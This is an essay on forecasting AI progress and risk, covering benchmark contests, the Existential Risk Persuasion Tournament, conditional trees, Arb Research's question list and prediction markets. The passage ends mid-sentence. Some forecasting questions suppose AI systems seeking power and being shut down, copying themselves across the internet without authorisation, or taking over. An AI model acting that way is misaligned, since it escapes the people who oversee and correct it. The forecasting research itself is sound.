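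Others answered that AI systems will have tools in practice, so banning tools would make the benchmark less informative about what the systems can do. One reader added that a language model could in theory contain something like a calculator, which would make the ban hard to define. The developer replied that the same distinction applies to people taking exams, who may do arithmetic in their heads but may not bring a machine.

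Both sides have a point, and a safety researcher might want scores both with and without tools. Testing a system with every tool a real user would have helps her judge what it could do if someone misused it. To find out whether models themselves are getting better at reasoning, she needs scores without tools, because otherwise a jump might only mean that somebody had connected a Python interpreter.

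The two sides were also partly discussing different questions. The developer had ruled out calculators in early 2022, in the comments on an older Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). The later questions, which shared Hypermind's rules, did not have this restriction. Steinhardt, who would decide unclear cases, had listed calculators as a possible source of progress in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, and gave about a 50 per cent chance that someone would try one if a large laboratory worked on mathematics that year. Calculators were therefore probably allowed in his contest, but a forecaster who had read only the older comments would have assumed the opposite.

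### 2024 and 2025

The last two rounds have no official public result for MATH. In March 2025, Metaculus still showed no result for June 2024. The final question closed on 29 June 2025. Metaculus had planned to resolve it at the end of August but had not done so by October.

The record in June 2025 was almost certainly above 94 per cent. The older question, without calculators, resolved at 94.8 per cent for 1 January 2025, and LLM Stats' *MATH Leaderboard*, which collects scores from many developers, lists 97.9 per cent for o3-mini, which OpenAI released later that month. Some developers test only a sample of 500 MATH problems, so a judge might have to decide whether a particular score counts. The Hypermind crowd had originally forecast 52 per cent for June 2025, with a range of about 40 to 60. In 2021 Steinhardt had thought that even 80 per cent by 2028 "just seems wild".

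The Metaculus crowd forecast of July 2022 came much closer, at 88 per cent on MATH and 93 per cent on MMLU by June 2025. Leading models had passed 90 per cent on MMLU by then. The MATH forecast was still too low, and the gap is larger than it looks in percentage points, because a model scoring 88 per cent gets more than twice as many problems wrong as one scoring 95 per cent.

By the last round, the best models scored close to the maximum on the two main benchmarks, which left little room to measure further progress. In early 2025, Metaculus users put half their probability for the final MATH score between 94.7 and 98.8. A forecast that narrow is easy to get right and would not help anyone decide what to work on. A four-year contest needs benchmarks that will still be hard in the fourth year, but in 2021 almost everyone expected MATH to meet that requirement.

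Steinhardt does not appear to have published an evaluation of the third or fourth year. His LessWrong posts, under the username jsteinhardt, run to March 2025 and include reports on only the first two years. His published results therefore cover four benchmarks for one year and two of those for a second year, although the largest prizes were for 2025.

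## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: superforecasters against AI experts

MATH and MMLU also appeared in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The participants were superforecasters and experts on particular dangers, such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast both benchmark scores and the chance that AI would wipe out humanity. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether those who forecast the next few years accurately tended to share a view of the long run.

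### Who took part and what they did

The tournament had 169 participants. The superforecasters were people with good records on shorter-range questions in Good Judgment tournaments. The institute's main report lists 80 experts, of whom 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run risks in general. That leaves 89 superforecasters, although Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI timeline forecasts with the institute, gives the totals as 89 experts and 80 superforecasters.

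The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), asked for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spend at least three hours a week on forecasting for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered each participant between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. The minimum pay for the minimum work came to roughly $40 to $55 an hour, far more than Hypermind's entrants could expect. Even so, about half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters.

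The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. About 42 per cent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. AI researchers who didn't take the subject seriously had little reason to spend a summer on the tournament.

Participants went through four stages, forecasting first alone and then in teams, and the two groups exchanged arguments only in the later stages. Each team wrote a rationale that summarised its members' main arguments for higher and lower forecasts. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, counted 59 questions. The institute later gave a total of 172, probably because it counted each date separately. Organisers asked everyone to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and to look at others too.

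### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

The long-range questions defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. An ordinary scoring rule is nearly useless for such questions. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2100 a 3 per cent chance, another gives it 0.4 per cent, and humanity survives. Their Brier penalties are 0.0009 and 0.000016, a difference too small to motivate anyone. They would also have to wait until 2100 for any reward, and would receive none if humanity died out.

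The organisers therefore asked teams to write rationales that would move other people's forecasts closer to the truth, and gave prizes for the best ones. They also rewarded participants for predicting what others would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the basic form, in which the organiser randomly splits skilled forecasters into two teams and asks each team to predict the other's median forecast. These predictions can be scored within days, even for a question about 2100.

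If both teams try to work out the truth, a forecaster's best guess about the other team's answer is her own best guess about the truth. Reciprocal scoring can fail if the teams collude or if everybody settles on an obvious number, so organisers have to make both difficult. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions with checkable answers. Forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those under a proper scoring rule, and both groups beat a control group with neither incentive.

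That experiment supports using the method for questions that skilled people can answer. It gives less support for using it on AI extinction, where whole groups may share a mistake. A participant who believes the risk is 10 per cent but expects the others to say 1 per cent will earn the most by predicting 1 per cent. The design paper proposed asking participants for both their own forecast and their prediction of other people's, which lets them state their real views. But the reward then depends only on the prediction of other people's forecasts, so the method relies on participants to report their own honestly.

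### Why the tournament included short-range AI questions

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wanted to mix short-range and long-range questions because questions about extinction take too long to settle, while those that can be settled soon are often only loosely related to it. Short-range questions about benchmark scores or spending on computing power could serve as early warnings. Ideally, each would be closely related to the long-range danger but only weakly related to the others, so that every answer added new information.

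An early warning can help to settle a disagreement only if the two sides give it different probabilities. Suppose worried forecasters give some development a 40 per cent chance by 2024 and unworried ones give it 10 per cent. A reader who first trusted both sides equally should put 80 per cent of her trust in the worried side if the development happens by then, and 40 per cent if it doesn't. If both sides had given it 20 per cent, the outcome would not change how much she should trust each.

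The experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to many of the tournament's short-range questions. Avital Morris and the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that these questions had failed as predictors of existential risk, because their results could not show which group was right about 2100.

### What the two groups expected from AI

The groups disagreed sharply about the long run. The all-causes figures below come from Karger's interview in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, and the forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) come from Hadshar. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was to decide whether AGI had arrived.

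| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |

The superforecasters gave a low estimate of extinction even though they thought there was about a three in four chance of AGI by 2100. In a survey after the tournament, their median for extinction caused by AI rose only to 1 per cent when they were asked to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Most of their disagreement with the AI experts was therefore about what would happen after AGI arrived.

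The AI experts' figures for AGI are medians of just five people, and a larger group might have given very different ones, as happened on another question. That question was whether world output in any year before 2100 would be more than 15 per cent above its earlier peak, as it might be if AI transformed the economy. During the tournament, the median answer from five AI experts was 25 per cent. In the survey afterwards, the median from 23 AI experts was 5 per cent. The superforecasters' median barely changed, from 2.75 to 3 per cent, and the gap between the groups shrank from about 22 percentage points to two. The survey didn't pay for accuracy, so the AI experts' later median isn't necessarily better.

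### How the AI forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They included questions about AI performance on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading test based on long passages). Another question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

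| Outcome | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU result | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY result | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each percentage is the probability the group had assigned to what happened, not a benchmark score or the share of forecasters who were right. The benchmark figures presumably cover all results at least as high as the actual one, since any exact score, such as 87.3, has almost no probability.

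On that reading, a good forecaster's figures should average about 50 per cent over many questions, not 100, as in Prieto's test of the Metaculus crowd. The experts' forecast for QuALITY, at 43.5 per cent, was therefore about right. Across the three benchmarks, the experts averaged 30 per cent and the superforecasters 12, so both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by much more.

The Olympiad figures are ordinary probabilities of an event, and an average that combines them with the benchmark figures is hard to interpret. On the gold medal, the two groups have similarly poor Brier scores, 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters. The logarithmic score separates them more clearly, at −2.45 and −3.77, because the experts gave the event almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did. A safety researcher who had planned for the experts' 8.6 per cent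 might at least have made some preparations for a gold medal.

The superforecasters also expected the largest AI experiment by 2024 to cost about $35 million. Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that a leak had already put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. These results agree with Steinhardt's provisional 2023 ranking, which placed AI experts above superforecasters. The evidence is still narrow, because the four successes came from one wave of progress in language models and so count for much less than four independent ones would.

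### Accuracy over all subjects

When the Forecasting Research Institute compared the groups on all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappeared. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, about the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles. This difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

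Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and here the experts made the larger errors. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

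The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts may have understood something that the superforecasters missed. Or specialists may simply be optimistic about the technology they follow, and AI happened to be the field where optimism was more accurate. Two fields are too few to decide between these explanations.

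Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Both methods did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the assumption of no change, and none that it beat the trend. A funder who wants forecasts of this kind could start with the trend line and ask forecasters when they expect the quantity to depart from it.

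### Did the more accurate forecasters worry more about AI?

The institute found no statistically significant correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risks, including those from AI. All of the correlations were close to zero.

This result rules out very little. If 110 people took part in the comparison, chance alone could produce a correlation anywhere between about −0.19 and 0.19. A score based on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls correlations toward zero. If only 30 per cent of the variation in scores came from lasting differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would appear as 0.3 × √0.3, or about 0.16, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a group of that size.

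Most of the 38 questions also had little to do with AI. Someone could have earned a good score by knowing that carbon capture was going slowly and that nuclear weapons would probably stay unused. The few AI questions matter most for this comparison, and the more worried group did better on them. But a correlation based on four related outcomes would mainly show who had been optimistic about language models in 2022. Someone who forecast a MATH score well could still be a poor judge of whether a much more capable system would turn against people.

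The null result counts against two popular arguments: that the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent deserves more trust because they have the better record, and that the experts' 3 per cent does because they anticipated AI progress. Neither group has yet proved accurate enough to justify ignoring the other.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how high other participants' long-range estimates of AI risk would be. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. That is plausible, but a person could also consistently believe that the next two years will look ordinary and that the danger lies in systems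 nobody has built yet. Her short-range forecasts would resemble everybody else's, and scoring forecasts before those systems arrived would not show whether she was right about the danger.

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent, so a yes would count heavily in the experts' favour, but a no would barely favour the superforecasters.

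### Did the participants know enough about AI?

Many readers dismissed the tournament because they thought its participants didn't understand AI. Alexander quoted McCluskey, who had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the 169 participants. Many superforecasters told McCluskey that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had disappointed people before. He had the most success with someone who found it a mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect, and he referred that person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. McCluskey also thought the discussion was spread over far too many questions.

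Other participants replied in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. One agreed with McCluskey about the lack of depth but blamed the people worried about AI instead, saying that most of them seemed to have only a superficial understanding of machine learning and had not dealt with serious criticism of their views. A biology expert admitted to copying everyone else's predictions on the AI questions. Copied forecasts make a crowd larger without adding information, which is a reason to prefer the AI experts' median to that of all experts, even though the AI experts' median is sometimes based on five people. Another participant claimed that the organisers had wrongly counted him as a superforecaster, and said that only about a third of his group had joined in the discussion.

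The teams' written rationales are better evidence of what participants knew, because they date from the tournament itself. Hadshar's extracts show teams discussing GPT-3, the idea that larger models might reach AGI without any new theory, and published forecasts by specialists. One team noted that Metaculus users had recently moved their forecast date for AGI much earlier. Others argued that deep learning was a dead end, or that quantum computers might supply the computing power for AI. So at least some of the teams had encountered the main arguments, along with others of varying quality.

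Not knowing much about AI probably explains part of the superforecasters' misses, since the AI experts did better on every AI outcome in the table. It can't be the whole explanation, because the experts also underestimated progress, as had the forecasters in Steinhardt's contest who followed AI closely.

It is less clear whether better-informed superforecasters would have worried more about extinction. In May 2023, after GPT-4 came out, the Forecasting Research Institute went back to a few participants, and most kept their forecasts. It then ran a longer exercise on AI alone with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The institute reported that the worried participants, all domain experts, gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent.

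Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants in the second exercise spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on it and largely came to understand each other's arguments, yet hardly moved closer together. He asked critics whether they really believed that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement, and saw no evidence that it would. His answer is convincing for this group, but it doesn't establish how carefully the original 169 participants had thought about AI. The institute had organised the second exercise partly because the first gave people too little opportunity to argue about AI.

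## Choosing questions that bear on decisions about AI risk

Many AI questions on forecasting platforms, like the short-range questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, have little bearing on decisions about AI risk. A test score is easy to look up, but it may give a safety researcher no reason to change her mind about the danger, let alone her plans. Wentworth addressed this by writing questions about research decisions. The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more systematic approach. It asked people who study AI risk which events would change their minds, turned those events into forecasting questions, and calculated how informative each one was.

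### Conditional trees

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the institute's work from May 2022 to October 2023 on a method named after the diagrams it produces. A conditional tree starts from someone's current estimate of a risk and branches at events that would raise or lower it. Each branch shows how likely the event is and what the estimate would become. The study applied the method to the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as in the tournament.

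The team interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and 3 superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the risk of extinction, then suggested events that had at least a 10 per cent chance of happening by some date, such as 2030, and would make them much more worried if they happened. They chose the best one and repeated the exercise for later dates. The team offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the risk above 10 per cent and only one put it below 1 per cent, so the events mostly reflect what people who are already worried look out for.

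The team then wrote the resolution rules itself, which spared the experts a tedious job, and ended up with 75 questions. Some events were very hard to turn into a rule. One expert wanted to know whether small groups would be able to make a virus that could wipe out humanity. Nobody can test that safely, so the question depends on whether most of a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists would think so. Another expert's event was the arrival of AI that plans and understands its strategic position, as defined by the writer Joe Carlsmith. That question resolves yes if Carlsmith says he is at least 90 per cent confident that such a system exists. On both questions, forecasters have to predict the judges' opinions, as traders do in tailcalled's markets.

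### The value of information

The study's measure builds on the logarithmic score. Suppose a forecaster now gives extinction a probability q, and would give it p after learning the answer to some question. If p is right, her expected logarithmic score improves by

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. She doesn't know the answer yet, so she weights the improvement after each answer by the chance she gives it:

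value of information = P(yes) × D(risk after yes, risk now) + P(no) × D(risk after no, risk now).

For example, a forecaster might put the risk of extinction at 1 per cent and give an event a 20 per cent chance. She would raise her risk estimate to 3 per cent if the event happened and lower it to 0.5 per cent if it didn't. Her numbers are consistent because the weighted average of the two possible estimates equals her current one (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1). If the average were 2 per cent, she would expect her estimate to rise on average, so it should already be higher.

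- After a yes, the improvement is 0.03 × ln(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) = 0.01316.
- After a no, it is 0.005 × ln(0.005/0.01) + 0.995 × ln(0.995/0.99) = 0.00155.

The value of the question is therefore 0.2 × 0.01316 + 0.8 × 0.00155 = 0.00387.

That number is hard to interpret by itself, so McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the value of learning for certain whether extinction will happen, which is the most any question could be worth to the same person. For someone who puts the probability of extinction at 1 per cent, the maximum is −0.01 × ln 0.01 − 0.99 × ln 0.99 = 0.0560. The question in the example is worth 6.9 per cent of that, so she expects the answer to remove that share of her uncertainty about extinction.

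Few real questions score as well. A question whose answer would only move her estimate to 1.1 or 0.9 per cent, with an even chance of each, would score 0.09 per cent of the maximum. A question about a dramatic event can also score badly if she thinks the event is almost impossible, because she expects to learn that it didn't happen, which would barely change her estimate.

### Which questions were informative

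Eight superforecasters rated the questions. All had taken part in the institute's longer exercise on AI, so they knew the worried side's arguments, but their average estimate of the risk was only 0.25 per cent. They first spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The team drew up a shortlist from these quick ratings and some from colleagues standing in for worried experts, then asked the superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each remaining question. The superforecasters gave careful ratings to 13 of the new questions and to ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold.

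The new questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For questions resolving between 2031 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). The popular question with the most traders on Manifold (1,023) was about films made by AI, and its value to the superforecasters rounded to zero.

Eleven worried experts, who put the risk at 17 per cent on average, also rated some of the questions. Each expert saw only a few, so four to six people answered each question. The table gives each question's value as a percentage of the maximum.

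| Event | Date | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems kill over a million people, which nobody intended, and a panel finds the world's response ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems keep many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
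| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI matches human intelligence (popular question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| No AGI exists that does well on tests of alignment | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The superforecasters cared most about visible harm, while the experts cared more about whether anyone had managed to align a very capable system. A question can therefore be of almost no use to one group and the most useful one available to the other. The popular question about human-level intelligence came third of the 13 that the experts rated, so the ninefold advantage found among sceptical superforecasters may not hold for worried experts. Each group was so small that some of these differences could easily be noise.

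The revenue question was the third most informative for the superforecasters, even though it concerns an ordinary economic quantity. This is encouraging because it shows that questions about measurable things can be informative.

### How far to trust the ninefold figure

One superforecaster's answer had a large effect on the average for the new 2030 questions. This person gave only a 0.5 per cent chance that AI systems would keep many people from voting or using their money, but would have raised their estimate of the risk of extinction from 0.1 to 10 per cent if it happened. By the formula above, the question scored 25 per cent of the maximum for that person and an average of about 0.5 per cent for the other seven. Without that answer, the average for the new questions would fall by about a third, but they would still be roughly six times as informative as the popular ones.

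The comparison is also between a screened shortlist and popular questions that nobody had screened for informativeness. The team included one 2030 question chosen at random from those with low quick ratings. It was about AI systems buying goods on their own, and it scored 0.02 per cent, below most of the popular questions. The average over all 75 might therefore be much lower. However, the screening was not very good at finding informative questions. It had eliminated the question about a million deaths, which turned out to be the superforecasters' favourite after the team put it back.

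The ratings also depend on people knowing how they would react to events that haven't happened. Many forecasters struggled with this at first and gave contradictory answers, such as a higher chance of both the event and extinction than of extinction alone. Seven of the superforecasters later estimated the risk for all sixteen combinations of answers to four of the best questions. If all four events happened, their estimate would be 10.7 times as high, and if none did, it would fall by about 70 per cent. By then their average estimate had already risen from 0.25 to 0.94 per cent, after two of them changed their minds between the surveys, which is a bigger shift than they had said most of the events would cause.

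Nobody can check the extinction estimates before 2100. But the institute could question the same people again after 2030, when the first questions resolve, and see whether they change their minds as much as they had predicted. This would test whether they understand their own reasoning, but not whether it is right.

The dates are a bigger problem for safety researchers, because anyone choosing a project this year must do so long before the most useful answers arrive. The experts rated the later questions at an average of 5.9 per cent of the maximum informativeness, against 0.63 per cent for the 2030 questions. The best 2030 question would remove only about 1 per cent of a worried expert's uncertainty.

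The measure also covers only beliefs, not decisions. As with Wentworth's markets on research lines, a less informative question could be more useful if its answer would help people choose between two projects. To measure that, the institute would have had to ask people what they would do after each answer, as well as what they would believe.

Finally, the method takes a lot of work. It required 24 interviews and a team of question writers, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future. They also suspect that complicated questions are less fun to forecast. If so, simpler questions, such as those about films, will continue to attract more people on forecasting platforms.

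### Arb Research's list and the resolution council

To get better questions, Open Philanthropy had commissioned a list from Arb Research, a small research consultancy. Arb drew up the list, *AI safety forecasting questions*, around the time GPT-4 came out in 2023. It covers the speed of progress, safety, regulation, military uses, warning signs and public opinion, among other subjects. Arb rated the importance of each question from one to three stars. These ratings are Arb's judgement, so they are quicker to produce than the institute's measure but harder to check.

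Many of the benchmark questions used in earlier contests received only one or two stars. The questions of when a model would get a perfect score on MMLU and when an AI would reach silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad each got one. Arb also warned that GPT-4 might have seen benchmark questions during training, which would make its scores a poor measure of its intelligence. One question that got three stars was when at least 15 per cent of new American patents would be for designs generated mainly by AI. Arb thought reaching that share would be an early sign that AI could design dangerous technology, and would also show that AI was useful across many industries.

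Arb sorted the three-star questions by what Open Philanthropy should do with them. Some, such as how much computing power the largest training run would use, were suitable for a tournament. Others needed rough calculations, a longer research project, or someone to collect the data. Arb labelled the rest impossible or too difficult to resolve, but suggested asking a group such as Samotsvety to forecast them anyway. One such question was how likely the first model trained with 10 or 100 times GPT-4's computing power would be to send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet.

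For many important questions, no source would ever publish an answer. So that forecasters could still be asked such questions, Arb proposed a "resolution council", a panel that would study the evidence when a question came due and give its best estimate. For example, the Chinese government is unlikely to announce how much it has spent on training AI models by 2040, but a few well-informed people could estimate it reasonably well.

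Forecasters would have to trust the council, and it would have to exist when needed. Some of Arb's questions run to 2050 or 2100, and by then everyone who agreed to serve may be unavailable. The council would also have to know more than the forecasters did. This is plausible for Chinese spending, since evidence will accumulate, but Arb admitted that it isn't for a question such as how much risk of an AI takeover a very large training run would create. If the training run goes ahead and nothing terrible happens, the council could still only estimate how great the danger was.

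Arb thought the earlier Metaculus tournament had only limited success, so it recommended trying the list on Manifold, which accepts loosely worded questions. But Metaculus also developed a subset of the questions for its own forecasters and published them in a series called The Future of AI, on subjects including leading AI models, laboratories' safety teams and the European Union's AI Act. Metaculus prefers explicit rules, so the questions that most needed a council were the least likely to suit it.

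### Has forecasting changed any decisions?

Better questions are worth paying for only if somebody acts on the answers. Abramovitch (2026) argued in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that hardly anybody does. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year and had made money on Polymarket, so he had reason to want forecasting to matter. He estimated that funders connected with effective altruism had spent nearly $100 million on it, and he knew of very few decisions that were demonstrably better as a result. By comparison, campaigners for hen welfare could point to hundreds of millions of birds out of cages.

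Abramovitch accepted that the early grants might have been reasonable bets, but argued that funders who make risky bets have to stop when they fail. He suspected that funding continued because forecasting had become part of the community's culture. In his view, people enjoy forecasting and feel that they are improving the world's knowledge when they make small changes, such as moving a market from 57 to 53 per cent. He also noted that most of the money had gone to platforms and software. If forecasts were useful, he would expect funders to pay for teams of forecasters or subsidise markets on important questions instead.

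Rosenberg (2026) defended forecasting in a comment on the article. He runs the Forecasting Research Institute, which had received tens of millions of dollars by Abramovitch's count, and he helped develop the conditional trees. He agreed that the impact of forecasting had been "far from the dream" he had for it, but said it had informed important decisions, most of which he could not discuss publicly.

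Rosenberg's best example is Coefficient Giving's call for proposals for better AI benchmarks. According to Rosenberg, the call was partly inspired by the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it cites. Participants had predicted that most existing benchmarks would soon be too easy for the best models, and the tournament had shown that progress on them would not settle the disagreement about risk. The tournament thus helped change a decision partly because its questions had turned out to be uninformative. Participants' forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, but this did no harm here because faster progress only made new benchmarks more urgent.

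The evidence about AI companies is weaker. Rosenberg believes the institute's work affected their scaling policies, the rules a company uses to decide what safeguards a more capable model needs. He did not say which companies or rules. One reader objected that those policies were poor or ignored, and that advice from superforecasters who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent might have made them worse. Rosenberg replied that the work had mostly been about biological weapons and cyberattacks, on which superforecasters and specialists largely agree. That is a good answer to the complaint about the advice, but outsiders can't judge the complaint about the policies without knowing what the companies would otherwise have done.

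Rosenberg listed presentations to the US Congressional Budget Office, the US government's AI standards centre and the British science department. He also said the institute had advised senior American national security officials, and that the International AI Safety Report cites its research. Officials are interested, but they can attend a talk or cite a study without changing their plans.

Another reader pointed out that forecasting might inform a decision and make it worse. Rosenberg agreed that it was not enough to say a forecast had informed a policy. The institute had shown its confidential cases to its funders and let them judge. This may be the best it can do for confidential work, but everyone else has to trust the assessment of funders who have already decided to pay for it.

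Abramovitch's comparison with hens is probably too demanding, because most research affects the world through other people's choices. Rosenberg preferred to compare the institute with think tanks and groups that publish data, though most evaluations of those had disappointed him too. He also argued that forecasting needs to improve AI policy only slightly to justify its cost. If forecasts made $5 billion of spending 2 per cent more effective, they would have repaid the whole $100 million. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has shown that the improvement is 2 per cent rather than zero.

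A commenter who works with the Social Science Prediction Platform, where people forecast the results of studies, suggested estimating the figure directly by asking what share of each organisation's spending the forecasts inform and how much they change that spending. She expected most organisations that showed an interest in forecasts to do nothing substantial with them. She knew of no randomised trial testing whether forecasts improve decisions, but was working on one.

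Abramovitch also posted the article on LessWrong, where an organiser of the 2025 and 2026 AI forecasting surveys wrote that they were meant to establish how fast AI was moving compared with what people expected and to find out who forecasts it well. They were not meant to produce predictions that would be directly useful for important decisions. He thought the benefits only just justified his 18 hours of work on the second survey, but an exercise that takes so little time can be worthwhile without changing many decisions.

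In Rosenberg's experience, the forecasts that most help decision-makers are often about policies, such as how much a particular safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. An official can use these forecasts to see what she could do about the events that the conditional trees identify as worrying. Funders could also test whether such forecasts affect their decisions, with almost no effort, by writing down what they intend to do before they read one. If they still did exactly what they had planned after reading twenty forecasts, Abramovitch's case would be much stronger.

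## Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi: open markets on AI

Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi are public prediction markets with many questions about AI companies and their models. Anyone can read the prices for free, so a safety researcher can get a forecast without commissioning one. How far she can rely on a price depends on who trades, how soon the question resolves and exactly what the resolution rule counts.

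### How the three markets work

Manifold users trade with play money called mana. Whoever opens a market writes the rule for resolving it and later decides the outcome. An automatic market maker provides a price even when a market has only a handful of traders.

Kalshi is an American exchange where people trade in dollars. It is regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees derivatives. Kalshi writes its own contracts and files the terms with the agency. One contract it filed was on how many points would separate the best OpenAI model from the best Google model in a public ranking (Kalshi, 2024).

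Polymarket also writes its own questions, but its traders pay in cryptocurrency and its main platform operates outside the United States. In November 2025 it opened a separate, regulated American platform to a small group of testers, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025).

| | Manifold | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | Play money | Cryptocurrency | US dollars |
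| Who writes the questions | Any user | The company | The company, which files them with the CFTC |
| How prices arise | A program trades with everyone | Traders' offers to each other | Traders' offers to each other |
| Who settles disputes | The market's creator | A vote on a blockchain | Kalshi |

Polymarket and Kalshi use order books, which list the prices at which people are willing to buy and sell. The displayed percentage may be a price at which nobody will trade. In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a 7 per cent chance that Anthropic would be worth between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion when it listed its shares. A "yes" contract cost 11.1 cents and a "no" cost 96.8 cents. Buying "no" at 96.8 is equivalent to selling "yes" at 3.2, so the 7 per cent was the midpoint between 3.2 and 11.1. Somebody who put the chance at 4 or 10 per cent would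 have found no offer worth accepting.

Disputes over how markets resolve are common enough to matter. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* points out that, with thousands of markets resolving every month, at least one is likely to involve an odd case. Kalshi decides such cases itself. Steptoe, a law firm, describes one in which Kalshi froze trading and settled at the last price, paying 74 cents on each "no" contract and 26 cents on each "yes". A trader who had backed "yes" complained to the CFTC. In December 2025, Polymarket's voters had to decide whether the limited opening of Polymarket's own American platform counted as a launch, a question on which traders had bet more than $59 million.

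On Manifold, a market's creator can explain how a claim will be judged after people have bet on it. One of the claims in the market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* is that AIs can do everything taught by a computer science degree. A trader asked what prevented this from being true already. The creator answered in August 2025 that it would require an established consensus that AI can fully replace a junior software engineer. That is a much harder test, since junior engineers do many things that no degree teaches. The market had 44 traders and put the claim at 45 per cent, but readers need to see the creator's answer to interpret that figure.

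### Betting on the top-ranked model

Kalshi and Polymarket run monthly markets on which AI model will be best at the end of the month. "Best" means first on the text leaderboard of Arena, a website where people compare models. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) explains how it works. A user sees two answers without knowing which models wrote them and votes for the better one. A statistical method called Bradley–Terry then turns the votes into scores, much as chess ratings come from games. If one model's score is d points higher than another's, people should prefer its answer with probability

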